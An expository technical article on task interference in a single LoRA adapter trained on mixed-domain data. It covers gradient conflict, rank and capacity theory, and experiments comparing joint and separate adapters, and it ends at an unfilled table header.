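# Task interference in a single fine-tuned adapter trained on data from several domains

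## How one low-rank adapter learns from mixed data

Task interference is competition between tasks for the same trained parameters. It can occur when people adapt a large language model to several domains at once. For example, a software firm that wants its model to get better at medicine, mathematics and code can train one adapter, a small add-on to the model, on a shuffled mixture of examples from all three. Training on mathematics sometimes improves the model's results in medicine, but sometimes one of the three domains comes out worse than it would have with its own adapter.

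### The low-rank update

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples. A loss function measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, and the gradient of the loss gives the direction in which to change each parameter to raise the loss fastest. Training repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, so the computer must store a gradient and some running statistics for each one. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) puts the memory needed for LLaMA2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, at about 60 gigabytes, more than twice what a good consumer graphics card has, compared with about 23 gigabytes using LoRA.

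LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the pretrained weights, meaning that training never changes them, and added a trainable correction to selected weight matrices. If $W_0$ is one such matrix, the adapted matrix is

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

$A$ has $r$ rows and one column per layer input, and $B$ has $r$ columns and one row per layer output. An input $x$ goes through the frozen weights and also through a side path, where $A$ reduces it to $r$ numbers and $B$ expands those to the size of the layer's output. The number $r$ is the rank, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. Hu and colleagues did not tune $\alpha$, because with the Adam optimizer, changing it has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate. $A$ starts with random values and $B$ with zeros, so $BA$ is zero at first and training begins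 from exactly the pretrained model.

A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, $A$ and $B$ have 8 × 4096 = 32,768 entries each, which makes 65,536 trainable parameters, or one for every 256 weights in the original matrix. After training, one can add $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to $W_0$ so that the adapted model runs exactly as fast as the original model.

### Why use one adapter for several domains

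Saving storage is the reason people give most often for sharing one adapter among tasks, but it is a weak reason unless there are many thousands of tasks or the device has very little storage. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disentangling Task Conflicts in Multi-Task LoRA via Orthogonal Gradient Projection* that one adapter shared among $N$ tasks needs only $1/N$ of the parameters of $N$ separate ones. But adapters are already small. In Hu and colleagues' GPT-3 example, the model takes 350 gigabytes and each adapter takes 35 megabytes, so a hundred adapted versions take about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred fully fine-tuned copies. Replacing the hundred adapters with one would save only about 3.5 gigabytes more, or about one percent of the total.

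A joint adapter is simpler to serve than several separate ones. Once an operator has added a task's adapter to the base weights, that copy of the model serves only that task, and Hu and colleagues concede that batching requests for different tasks is then not straightforward. The operator can instead keep the adapters separate and pick one for each request, but this is somewhat slower and requires a way to choose the right adapter. A question about a drug dose, for example, may call for both medicine and arithmetic. A joint adapter avoids the choice because the operator adds it to the base weights once and sends every request to the same model.

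The remaining reason is that training on one domain can improve a model's performance on another. A small medical dataset may contain too little worked reasoning to train a model well, and mathematics data can supply some.

Comparing five separate adapters with one joint adapter of the same rank changes both whether the domains share parameters and how many parameters there are, which matters for much of the evidence. For the 4096 by 4096 matrix, five separate adapters of rank 8 have 327,680 parameters in total, while one joint adapter of rank 8 has 65,536. The joint adapter would need rank 40 to match that total.

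### The joint objective and its gradients

Training on mixed data means minimizing a weighted sum of the task losses,

$$\min_{A,B}\ \sum_{t} w_t\,\mathcal{L}_t(A,B),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the loss on task $t$ and $w_t$ its weight. Yang and colleagues describe equal weights as typical. Someone who just pools the datasets and shuffles them never writes down any weights, but the weights exist all the same, since a domain with twice as many examples pulls on the adapter about twice as often. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Adaptive Multi-Task LoRA*, make the link explicit. They train one adapter on knowledge, mathematics, code, reasoning and medicine, and a single number per domain sets both the weight of its loss and its share of the sampled examples.

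To see where the tasks meet, let $G_t$ be the gradient of task $t$'s loss with respect to the whole adapted matrix $W$. Full fine-tuning would use $G_t$ directly. In LoRA it has to pass through the two thin matrices, and the chain rule, as Oh, Baik and Lee (2026), in *SDS-LoRA*, write it out, gives

$$\nabla_A \mathcal{L}_t = \frac{\alpha}{r}B^\top G_t, \qquad \nabla_B \mathcal{L}_t = \frac{\alpha}{r}G_t A^\top.$$

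For the joint objective one replaces $G_t$ by the weighted sum $\sum_t w_t G_t$. Neither $A$ nor $B$ carries an index $t$. Every task writes to the same two matrices, and nothing in the formula tells the adapter which task an example came from; it has only the input $x$ to go on. (Designs with several $B$ matrices or with a router, a small network that picks among adapter parts, exist to change this.)

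Full fine-tuning on mixed data also sums all the tasks' gradients in one matrix, so sharing is not unique to LoRA. But LoRA filters each task's gradient through weights that the other tasks influence. Task $t$'s gradient is multiplied by $B^\top$ before it reaches $A$, and by the middle of training all the other tasks have helped to shape $B$.

The very first step shows the filter at its plainest. Because $B$ is zero, the gradient for $A$ is zero too, and only $B$ moves. With learning rate $\eta$, initial matrix $A_0$ and $G$ for the summed gradient, the derivation in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) comes to

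$$\Delta W = -\eta\left(\frac{\alpha}{r}\right)^2 G\,A_0^\top A_0,$$

where full fine-tuning would have made the change $-\eta G$. Mathematics, code and medicine thus all make their first mark through the same $r$ input directions, which a random number generator picked before anyone looked at the data.

Later in training, the filter becomes uneven rather than random. Oh and colleagues found that the singular values of trained $A$ and $B$ (the factors by which a matrix stretches different directions) vary widely, which amplifies gradients along a few dominant directions and shrinks them along the rest. They did not study mixed data, but the formulas seem to imply that if one task has enlarged a direction in $B$, every other task's gradient for $A$ is also magnified along that direction, whether or not it is useful for those tasks.

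### Transfer and gradient conflict

*A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (Zhuang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) formally defines a domain as a space of possible inputs together with a probability distribution over them, and a task as a set of possible labels together with the function that assigns them. For example, film reviews and restaurant reviews are two domains, while judging a review's mood and guessing its author's age are two tasks. The distinction is less clear with language models, because every task is text prediction, and researchers commonly call mathematics a domain in one paper and a task in another. The difference hardly matters for the joint objective, where anything with its own loss in the sum counts as a task.

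Transfer is the effect of training on one task on performance in another. It is positive when the other task improves and negative when it gets worse. *A Survey on Negative Transfer* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative transfer gap as the test error on the target domain after training with the other domain's data, minus the test error of the same algorithm without that data. A gap above zero means negative transfer. For adapters, the equivalent gap is a task's error under the joint adapter minus its error under an adapter trained on that task alone.

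The gap is an average, so it can hide differences between individual questions. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares two models trained by reinforcement learning (training on rewards for correct answers), one on mathematics alone and one on several domains. Each made 64 attempts at each of the 30 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition. The multi-domain model did better on 16 problems, worse on 11 and equally well on 3. The experiment was not specific to LoRA, but it shows that a model with a small net gain on a domain's benchmark may have become worse at a third of the questions.

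Gradient conflict is a narrower notion, and it concerns a single moment in training. Take all the entries of $A$ and $B$ as one long list of parameters, and let $g_i$ and $g_j$ be the gradients of two tasks' losses with respect to that list. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call the gradients conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative:

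$$\cos\phi_{ij} = \frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_j\rVert} < 0.$$

Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) show in *Recon* why the line is drawn at zero. Suppose the parameters take a small step for task $i$ alone, $-\eta g_i$. To first order, the loss of task $j$ then changes by $-\eta\, g_i\cdot g_j$, so it falls if the dot product is positive and rises if it is negative. This assumes a plain gradient step. Adam rescales every coordinate, so in practice the sign is only a guide. Yang and colleagues compute the cosine for $A$ and $B$ separately. They interpret a conflict in $A$ as disagreement over which features to extract from the input, and a conflict in $B$ as disagreement over what to do with them.

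In joint training, each step follows the sum of the task gradients, so whether it causes negative transfer depends on the gradients' lengths as well as how sharply they conflict. Suppose two tasks have equal weights. If their gradients are equally long, then to first order the step never raises either loss, and if they point in opposite directions, they cancel and the parameters don't move. If the lengths differ, the step can raise the loss of the task with the shorter gradient. For example, suppose there are just two parameters and the gradients are (4, 1) and (−1, 1). Their cosine is about −0.51 and their sum is (3, 2). To first order, a step against the sum with learning rate η lowers the first task's loss by 14η and raises the second's by η.

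Yu and colleagues similarly write that conflicting gradients "are not detrimental on their own". They expect harm when conflict coincides with a large difference in gradient size and with high curvature, meaning that the slope changes quickly along the step. The step then helps the dominant task less than expected and harms the other task more. Even as a warning sign, the cosine has a mixed record. In *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023), the share of conflicting pairs did not correlate well with model performance. Conflict at one step is therefore not enough evidence to establish how tasks transfer in the finished adapter.

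### Three kinds of mixed data

*Exploring Training on Heterogeneous Data with Mixture of Low-rank Adapters* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways data can be mixed. These categories apply here, but the paper's results do not carry over directly, because the experiments used image models and trained the adapters together with the main network instead of freezing it.

- **Different input domains, one target.** The model has to name the same objects in paintings, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. A text equivalent would be judging the mood of film reviews and of restaurant reviews.
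- **Different tasks, each with its own inputs.** Their example is medical diagnosis, where each diagnostic target comes with its own data. Mathematics, code and medicine in one training set belong here as well.
- **Different tasks on the same input.** In scene understanding, one image of a room has to yield both a label for every pixel and an estimate of its distance. In text, one might ask for a summary of a clinical note and also for its billing code.

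These kinds of mixture probably affect a joint adapter differently. When the target is the same in every domain, the correct outputs are similar, so most of what the adapter learns from one domain should help with the others. When the inputs differ, the adapter can in principle use $x$ to distinguish a theorem from a patient record and respond differently to each. When the input is shared, only the instruction ("summarize" or "give the code") distinguishes the tasks, and the same few directions must produce two different outputs for nearly identical text. A method that works on one kind of mixture may therefore help little on another, and a result for four styles of picture is weak evidence about mathematics and medicine.

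### Forgetting, and combining finished adapters

Two other problems are often called interference. The older is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it had learned when it trains on something new. McCloskey and Cohen gave the classic demonstration in 1989. They taught a small network the sums with one (1 + 1, 1 + 2 and so on) and then the sums with two. After a single round of the new sums, it could no longer answer the old ones properly. In a second experiment they used two lists of word pairs, and the network learned both without difficulty when it trained on them together. Forgetting comes from the order of training. In joint training, every task's examples keep appearing until the end, so order can't explain why a task does badly. The cause is that training has produced a compromise in the adapter's weights that fits the other tasks better.

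Forgetting and negative transfer can be hard to tell apart in a results table. In *Tensorized Clustered LoRA Merging for Multi-Task Interference*, Su, Mo and colleagues (2025) trained one LoRA adapter on a joint dataset and tested it on ten benchmarks. Compared with the unadapted model, the average score rose from 59.5 to 63.1 percent with Mistral-7B but fell from 66.6 to 65.4 percent with Phi-3. They suggest that Phi-3's drop may come from forgetting what it learned in earlier training. This can happen even though the original weights stay frozen, because the adapter's output is added to theirs and can outweigh it. The drop alone doesn't show whether the tasks were hurting one another, because testing for negative transfer would require a comparison with separate adapters.

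Su and colleagues mainly study the other problem, interference between adapters that are trained separately and then combined. The simplest method averages the finished updates, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i B_iA_i$, and adds the result to the base weights. Updates that point in opposite directions cancel. The method is attractive because it needs no further training, but this also means that no gradient step can correct the cancellation. In joint training, a conflict between tasks affects the summed loss while the parameters can still change. However, a joint adapter must fit everything it learns for all $N$ tasks into rank $r$, whereas an average of $N$ rank-$r$ updates can have rank up to $Nr$.

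## Theory: what one low-rank update can hold for several tasks

A joint adapter can fail its tasks for two reasons. It may have too few independent directions for everything the tasks need, or the tasks may need different outputs for inputs that are indistinguishable to the adapter. Raising the rank fixes only the first problem. Two small examples show the difference, using one adapted matrix and squared error. They omit the factor $\alpha/r$, which $B$ can absorb.

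### Too few directions

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs. Task 1 always has the input $e_1=(1,0)$ and needs the adapter to add 3 to the first output. Task 2 always has the input $e_2=(0,1)$ and needs the adapter to add 1 to the second output. The ideal update is

$$\Delta^*=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\mathrm{diag}(3,1),$$

which has rank 2. The best rank-1 update is diag(3,0). It serves task 1 perfectly and does nothing for task 2, whose squared error is 1. At rank 2 the error disappears. Task 2 bears the whole loss simply because it needed the smaller change.

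Rank limits the number of directions, but several tasks can share one direction. If both tasks needed their number added to the first output, the rank-1 matrix with rows (3, 1) and (0, 0) would satisfy both. A single task can also need many directions.

### Opposite outputs for the same input

Suppose two tasks share the input $x=1$, but the correct output is +1 for task 1 and −1 for task 2. Any update produces the same output $m$ for both, so the total squared error is $(m-1)^2+(m+1)^2=2m^2+2$. This is smallest at $m=0$, where each task has a squared error of 1. A higher rank can't reduce this error, because a function of any size returns only one output for a given input.

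Solving both tasks requires some way to identify which task an input belongs to. If the input has a second coordinate that is +1 for task 1 and −1 for task 2, a rank-1 update can solve both tasks exactly by copying that coordinate to the output. A separate $B$ matrix or a single trainable number for each task would also work.

Language models usually get an instruction that identifies the task, but it may have only a small effect on the layer's input. If the marker is ±0.1 instead of ±1, an exact solution still exists, but it needs a weight of 10 on the marker. Weight decay penalizes large weights, and a short training run may end before the weight grows that large. So two tasks on the same clinical note may interfere for most of training even if one update could fit both.

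### The error that remains at a given rank

The diag(3,1) example is a case of a classical theorem on matrix approximation. Suppose one update $\Delta^*$ would serve every task, and let $\Sigma=\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ describe how the mixed inputs are distributed. The smallest squared error at rank $r$ is then

$$\min_{\mathrm{rank}(M)\le r}\ \mathbb{E}\lVert (M-\Delta^*)x\rVert^2=\sum_{j>r}\sigma_j\!\left(\Delta^*\Sigma^{1/2}\right)^2,$$

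where $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ are singular values. The best adapter keeps the $r$ largest and discards the rest, and the error is the sum of the squares of the discarded ones.

Because of the factor $\Sigma^{1/2}$, the data mixture determines which task the best rank-1 update fits, even when the tasks stay the same. If task 2 supplies a share $p$ of the examples, the weighted singular values are $3\sqrt{1-p}$ for task 1 and $\sqrt p$ for task 2. Once task 2 has more than nine times as many examples as task 1, its value is the larger one. The best rank-1 update then switches to diag(0,1), and task 1 has a squared error of 9.

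If no single update suits all the tasks, disagreement adds a second term. Let task $t$ have weight $w_t$, ideal update $\Delta_t$ and input matrix $\Sigma_t$. Write $S=\sum_t w_t\Sigma_t$, and let $\bar M=(\sum_t w_t\Delta_t\Sigma_t)S^{-1}$ be the best joint update of unlimited rank. Completing the square gives

$$\sum_t w_t\,\mathbb{E}_t\lVert (M-\Delta_t)x\rVert^2 = D+\lVert (M-\bar M)S^{1/2}\rVert_F^2,$$

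where $D$ is the error that remains at $\bar M$. No choice of rank changes $D$. The other term is the squared distance from $\bar M$, summed over all weighted entries, and at rank $r$ its minimum is again the sum of the squared discarded singular values. In the diag(3,1) example $D$ is zero, and in the plus-and-minus example $D$ is the entire error. All of this is exact for one linear layer with squared error. For a deep network it is at best an approximation near a solution.

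*Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (Arunan J, 2026) proves a version of the result for LoRA trained on $n$ examples. The proof assumes that some update of rank $r^*$ is optimal and that the loss is roughly quadratic around it. If the adapter's rank $r$ is below $r^*$, the excess error is proportional to the sum of the squared discarded singular values. If $r$ is above $r^*$, the excess error grows like $rd/n$, where $d$ is the layer's width, because the unneeded directions fit noise. For example, if rank 8 is enough, using rank 64 multiplies the excess error by eight.

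The $rd/n$ rate also suggests that joint training saves data only to the extent that the tasks need the same directions. Suppose each of $T$ tasks has $n$ examples and needs $\rho$ directions. Separate adapters have an error of order $\rho d/n$. If the tasks share no directions, the joint adapter needs rank $T\rho$ but has $Tn$ examples, so its error is of the same order. If they all need the same $\rho$ directions, the error falls to order $\rho d/(Tn)$.

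Some disagreement is tolerable when data are scarce. Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs*, work out the exact trade-off for linear regression with no limit on rank. Let $B$ be the average squared distance of the $M$ tasks' true coefficients from their mean, and $V$ the error from noise when each task has its own fit. One shared fit has error $B+V/M$, so it beats separate fits exactly when

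$$B<V\left(1-\frac1M\right).$$

For example, let two tasks have true coefficients of 1.2 and 0.8 and a noise variance of 1. Then $B=0.04$ and $V=1/n$, so sharing gives a lower error than separate estimates with up to 12 examples per task, and a higher error from 13 on. Moving each task's estimate only part of the way toward the average does better than either full sharing or separate estimates. This setting is much simpler than a language model (for example, every task has the same input distribution), but the result explains why training on the same two domains together might help when the dataset is small and hurt when it is large.

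### Capacity and redundancy

Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, approaches the shortage of directions through information theory. All tasks read a shared representation $Z$ of the input $X$, and $Z$ carries at most $C$ bits of information about $X$. Each task then predicts its own label $Y_t$ from $Z$. The central inequality is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(Z;Y_t)\ \le\ C+\mathrm{TC}(Y_1,\dots,Y_T).$$

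Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits one variable reveals about another. TC is total correlation, the sum of the labels' separate entropies minus their joint entropy, which measures how redundant the labels are. Suppose there are ten yes/no labels, each equally likely to be yes or no. If they are always identical, their total correlation is 10 − 1 = 9 bits, and one bit of capacity is enough to determine all ten. If they are independent, their total correlation is zero, and one bit of capacity provides only a tenth of a bit per task on average. Keeping $b$ bits for each of $T$ independent tasks requires a capacity of at least $Tb$ bits.

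The inequality is a theorem, and its proof needs little beyond the assumption that $Z$ depends on the labels only through $X$. The step from capacity to rank is less secure. In LoRA the shared representation is $A\phi(X)$, a list of $r$ real numbers, where $\phi(X)$ is the layer's input. Real numbers can carry unlimited information, so Khan adds imaginary Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to obtain a finite capacity. If the signal's total variance is at most $\kappa$, the capacity is at most

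$$\frac r2\log\left(1+\frac{\kappa}{r\sigma^2}\right).$$

Khan concludes from this that rank must grow roughly linearly with the number of distinct task directions, or of clusters of related tasks. That follows if each added direction has a fixed signal strength. If $\kappa$ is fixed instead, the bound levels off as the rank grows. Since a real adapter has no such noise, the formula can't be used to choose between rank 8 and rank 80. It is a reasoned proxy, and the linear rule is an unproved prediction about LoRA.

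Two other assumptions limit what the theory covers. First, it assumes that the tasks label the same input, since total correlation compares those labels. This suits a text with twelve possible emotion labels better than a mixture of theorems and patient records. Khan handles separate inputs by conditioning on task identity. Second, it assumes that each task has its own predictor on top of $Z$. Labels that are always opposite then count as fully redundant, because one task's predictor can flip the sign. A joint adapter that feeds a common output layer has no separate predictor for each task, so the theory does not cover the plus-and-minus problem.

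Khan checked the inequality on synthetic Gaussian data with 20 input dimensions. As predicted, information per task fell as the number of unrelated tasks grew, and extra rank stopped helping once the representation spanned all the task directions. These results confirm the algebra, but the data came from the same linear model that the formulas assume.

The results of tests with real adapters are harder to explain by a shortage of capacity. Khan trained adapters on BERT, a small language model, to predict the twelve most common labels in GoEmotions, a set of texts annotated with emotions. The score was the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A joint adapter scored 0.744 at rank 4 and 0.682 at rank 32. On eight tasks from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark, its score stayed near 0.71 from rank 2 to rank 64. If low rank had been limiting the scores, such large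 increases in rank should have raised them.

Splitting one rank-8 adapter into smaller adapters for clusters of similar emotions, with the same total rank, raised the score on GoEmotions from 0.708 to 0.821. Random clusters averaged 0.800, and about 9 percent of the 45 random groupings did at least as well as the similarity-based one. Around four-fifths of the gain therefore came from splitting the adapter, regardless of which emotions were grouped together, so the result is weak support for the idea that related tasks in particular should share an adapter.

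### Rank and error inside attention

The singular-value formula measures error in a layer's output, but people often apply LoRA to attention, where a softmax follows. An attention head scores the current position's query vector against the key vector of every available position, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities that determine how much each position contributes. *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (Conangla Planes, 2026) bounds how closely a rank-$r$ update to the query matrix can reproduce a target attention pattern produced by an unrestricted update $\Delta^*$ to the same matrix.

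The discarded part is now $T_r=\sum_{j>r}\sigma_j(G^{1/2}\Delta^*\Sigma^{1/2})^2$, where $\Sigma$ describes the inputs to the query matrix and $G$ describes the keys. A large direction in $\Delta^*$ costs nothing to discard if the data never activate it. With the error measured as KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions agree, the best achievable error $\mathcal{E}_r$ satisfies

$$c\,\min\{T_r,\sqrt{T_r}\}\ \le\ \mathcal{E}_r\ \le\ \min\{T_r/4,\sqrt{2T_r}\}.$$

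Both bounds are proven, but the lower bound requires that no target probability be too close to zero, that rare inputs not dominate the error, and that the keys be statistically independent of the query inputs. Its constant $c$ can also be tiny. In an illustrative calculation by Conangla Planes, the constants in the two bounds differ by a factor of about 20,000. The upper bound is more useful in practice because an explicit adapter achieves it.

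The independence assumption is especially hard to defend for mixed data, because a mathematics text supplies both mathematical queries and mathematical keys. Conangla Planes proves a variant that allows this dependence, but it introduces further constants that need justification. Both versions start from one target update, so they assume that the disagreement between tasks has already been resolved. They also cover only the attention probabilities and do not bound the loss on any task.

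Softmax can lower the rank an adapter needs to match a target. For two positions with scores (5, 0), the probabilities are about 0.993 and 0.007, and doubling the scores to (10, 0) barely changes them. An adapter can therefore get the scores badly wrong and still produce nearly the right attention, as long as the attention is sharp. Conangla Planes constructs a family of targets with $k$ contexts in which matching the scores exactly takes rank $k$, but rank $k-\lfloor k/3\rfloor$ is enough to come arbitrarily close to the limiting attention (rank 6 instead of 9 for nine contexts). The saving is proved only for this artificial family, and the scores must grow without limit as the match improves. It is not known how often trained models benefit from it.

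The nominal rank can also understate an adapter's effect on attention. When one LoRA update covers the query matrix of all heads, a single direction can affect several heads. When LoRA updates both queries and keys, the combined change to the attention scores can have rank up to the sum of the two updates' ranks.

### Does low rank make gradients collide?

A common explanation for interference in LoRA is that fewer dimensions leave less room for the tasks' gradients to point in compatible directions. Yang and colleagues posit that the rank limit makes conflicts more frequent and more severe than in full fine-tuning. They report benchmark scores at ranks 4 to 32, but they don't prove the claim or measure gradients. They reason partly that the limit makes one task's best path more likely to lie at right angles to another's, but gradients at right angles have a cosine of zero, which is not a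 conflict by their own definition.

The geometry of random directions doesn't support the argument either. Two random vectors have a negative cosine half the time in any number of dimensions, but the typical size of the cosine shrinks as about one over the square root of the dimension. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, this is roughly 0.0002 under full fine-tuning and 0.004 for a rank-8 adapter, so chance conflict is negligible in both.

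Real gradients are not random, and LoRA filters them through $A$ and $B$. At the first step, only $B$ changes, and the dot product of two tasks' gradients, averaged over the random draws of $A$, is a positive multiple of their dot product under full fine-tuning. The filtering therefore adds noise at this step but no bias toward conflict. Later in training, the learned matrices could raise or lower the cosine between the gradients, and the algebra alone doesn't determine which.

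The small examples also show that conflict and lack of capacity can occur separately. At diag(3,0), task 2 has failed completely, yet its gradient is exactly zero, so no conflict is visible. The gradient for $B$ is zero because $A$ maps task 2's input to zero, and the gradient for $A$ is zero because $B$ contributes nothing to the second output. By contrast, in the plus-and-minus example with a marker of ±0.1, a rank-1 update solves both tasks, but their gradients at the start of full fine-tuning have a cosine of −0.98.

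*Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (Steele, 2026) reports something like the diag(3,0) case in a real model. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and Steele compared two groups of sentence pairs, those on which human annotators agreed and those on which they were split. Under rank-4 LoRA, the two groups' gradients stayed aligned, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the loss on the disputed pairs rose. Under full fine-tuning, the cosine fell from about 0.95 to 0.25, and the loss fell for both groups.

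This is the opposite of what the crowding argument predicts, but the evidence is weak. The gradient measurements come from one model and one random seed, and the groups belong to a single task. Both methods also used the same learning rate, which may have left the LoRA model at an earlier stage of learning. Since the gradients under full fine-tuning were also closely aligned at first, the cosine under LoRA may be high partly because the adapter had not moved far.

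*Scalable Multi-Task Low-Rank Model Adaptation* (2026) attributes the amplified conflict to the softmax in attention rather than to rank. Raising one position's probability lowers all the others, so a difference between tasks at one position spreads to every position. The formula for the softmax derivative shows this coupling and doesn't include rank. But the formula doesn't show that the coupling makes cosines more negative on average, so this explanation is also a conjecture.

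If crowding were the main problem, adding rank should relieve it. *Routing Is Not Enough* (2026) tested DR-LoRA, which increases the rank on a fixed schedule during training. Negative transfer was 68 percent worse than with an ordinary fixed-rank adapter on a biomedical pair of domains, and about the same on a milder pair, code and mathematics. The paper attributes the biomedical result to gradient interference, but the schedule also changes the course of training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rank.

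In *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), Steele argues that when tasks are learned one after another and their gradients point in very different directions, rank hardly affects forgetting. In synthetic tests, forgetting varied by less than 1 percent across ranks 1 to 32; on real benchmarks, it varied by 10 to 19 percent. The argument depends on the gradients effectively using about one direction whatever the nominal rank, which Steele observes but does not prove. If that also holds in joint training, much of an adapter's rank could go unused even when its tasks interfere with each other.

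### Why training may miss a good solution

The capacity results above apply to the best adapter that exists at a given rank, but training may not find it. In the diag(3,1) example, the gradient vanishes at the rank-1 update diag(0,1), even though task 1 has an error of 9. This is a saddle point, so a small nudge lets training escape, perhaps slowly. A spurious local minimum is worse, because every small step from it raises the loss even though a better solution exists elsewhere.

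Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* that low-rank optimal solutions exist when training includes weight decay. They argue that an update changes the frozen network's output only through the update's effect on the training inputs, so many updates are equivalent and one of them has limited rank. For the query matrix of one attention head, that rank is at most the width of the head's query vectors, however many tasks the data contain. For a general 4096 by 4096 matrix whose training inputs span every dimension, the bound is uninformative because it exceeds 4096, the matrix's maximum possible rank. They state that their theorem does not rule out spurious local minima.

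Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape*, do rule them out, under stronger conditions. Let $r^*$ be the rank of the best solution, and let $q$ be the ratio of the loss's largest to smallest curvature along low-rank directions between a candidate and that solution. Their condition, rewritten in terms of $q$, is

$$\frac{r}{r^*}>(q-1)^2.$$

When it holds, any point with zero gradient and no downward curvature is the global optimum. If the best solution has rank 8, any rank above 32 is enough when $q=3$, and any rank above 648 is enough when $q=10$. The theorem covers one adapted matrix and requires strictly positive curvature in every relevant direction, a condition that fails if the data don't constrain some direction.

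Extra rank can therefore make training easier even when the final solution doesn't need it. This is compatible with Arunan J's warning that unneeded rank fits noise, which concerns how well the minimum of the training loss generalizes rather than whether training reaches it. Mixed data may affect both sides of the condition. More domains can raise $r^*$, but Zhang and colleagues also find that data covering more of the model's internal directions improve the curvature ratio. Even a guarantee of reaching the global optimum would apply only to the summed loss, and diag(3,0) is a global optimum that does nothing for task 2.

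One of Khan's supplementary tests suggests that ordinary training misses good joint solutions. In an earlier version of the emotion experiment, a rank-4 adapter trained jointly in the ordinary way scored 0.725. An adapter of the same rank scored 0.903 with gradient surgery, which removes the part of each task's gradient that opposes another's, and 0.894 with GradNorm, which rebalances the tasks' losses so that they learn at similar rates. Rank 4 therefore had room for a much better joint solution than ordinary training found. GradNorm did almost as well as gradient surgery without changing the gradients' directions, so unequal gradient sizes may have been as harmful as conflicting directions.

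## Experiments that compare a joint adapter with separate ones

The most direct way to test for task interference is to train one adapter on the pooled data from all the tasks and a separate adapter of the same rank on each task, using the same base model, and then score them all on the same test questions. In published results, the joint adapter scores higher than the separate ones about as often as it scores lower. Some of the differences are due as much to the experimental set-up as to the tasks.

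### What to hold fixed

Suppose each of three tasks has 10,000 training examples and the batch size is 100. A separate adapter needs 100 steps to see its whole dataset. The joint adapter needs 300 steps to see the pooled data, so in one epoch (one pass through the data) it sees each example as often as the separate adapters do but makes three times as many weight updates as each of them. If the researcher limits it to 100 steps, it sees only a third of each task's examples and may perform worse simply because it is undertrained. Putting 100 examples of every task into each batch equalizes steps and exposure but triples the batch size. If the datasets differ in size, the small ones must also repeat or the large ones must stop early.

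Experiments can sensibly match the size of joint and separate adapters by rank or by total parameters. Giving every adapter the same rank shows how much performance is lost by storing one adapter instead of several. Giving the joint adapter as many parameters as the separate ones combined shows whether dividing those parameters among the tasks works better than sharing them. A joint adapter can do worse than separate ones at equal rank but better at equal total parameters. *JIVEAdapter* (2026), which adds a small update for each task to a shared one, matches the effective rank available to each task.

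The best learning rate may also differ between the two designs, so a rate tuned on one can put the other at a disadvantage. Separate adapters can each stop training at the epoch that suits them, while a joint adapter stops once for all tasks, when it may already be overfitting a small dataset and still improving on a large one. This shared stopping point can hurt the joint adapter even if the tasks don't compete for parameters.

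### A small model on three GLUE tasks

In January 2026, Yang and colleagues reported clear negative transfer on RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters. They used three GLUE benchmark tasks: MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), QQP (whether two questions mean the same) and SST-2 (whether a film review is positive). Every adapter had rank 8 and changed the query and value matrices. Training lasted ten epochs, with 32 examples per task in each batch and a learning rate of 0.0005.

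The separate adapters averaged 89.9 and the joint adapter 88.4. The joint adapter lost 1.5 points on MNLI, 1.6 on QQP and 1.4 on SST-2. Such an even loss is a little surprising, because if the tasks were competing for too few directions, some might do well at the expense of others, as in the diag(3,1) example. It could also mean that the joint adapter was less well trained overall.

Part of the gap is due to size, since the three separate adapters together have three times as many parameters as the joint one. When Yang and colleagues increased the joint adapter's rank, its average score rose from 87.8 at rank 4 to 88.4 at rank 8, 88.9 at rank 16 and 89.2 at rank 32. They didn't test rank 24, which would match the separate adapters' total parameter count, but interpolation suggests a score of about 89.1, which would close nearly half of the gap.

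The cause of the other half is less clear. Even at rank 32, where the joint adapter has a third more parameters than the three separate ones combined, it trails them by 0.7 points. Interference could explain this gap, but so could the use of one learning rate throughout, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The separate adapters might also have improved at rank 32, but the paper gives their scores only at rank 8. Gradient projection raised the joint average to 89.6 without adding parameters, so rank 8 was not a hard limit for joint training.

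The benefit from rank may not be general either, since Khan's joint BERT adapter gained nothing from it on GLUE.

### Models with seven or eight billion parameters

Two papers made the comparison on larger models. Yang, Muhtar and colleagues (2025), in *MTL-LoRA*, tested ordinary joint and separate adapters as baselines for a design that adds task-specific parts. They used GLUE and a private dataset of 14 advertising tasks that involve judging whether an ad is relevant to a search query. Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, used eight sets of commonsense questions, eight varied language tasks with 300 training examples each, and five sets of mathematics problems.

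| Source | Model | Tasks | Separate | Joint | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
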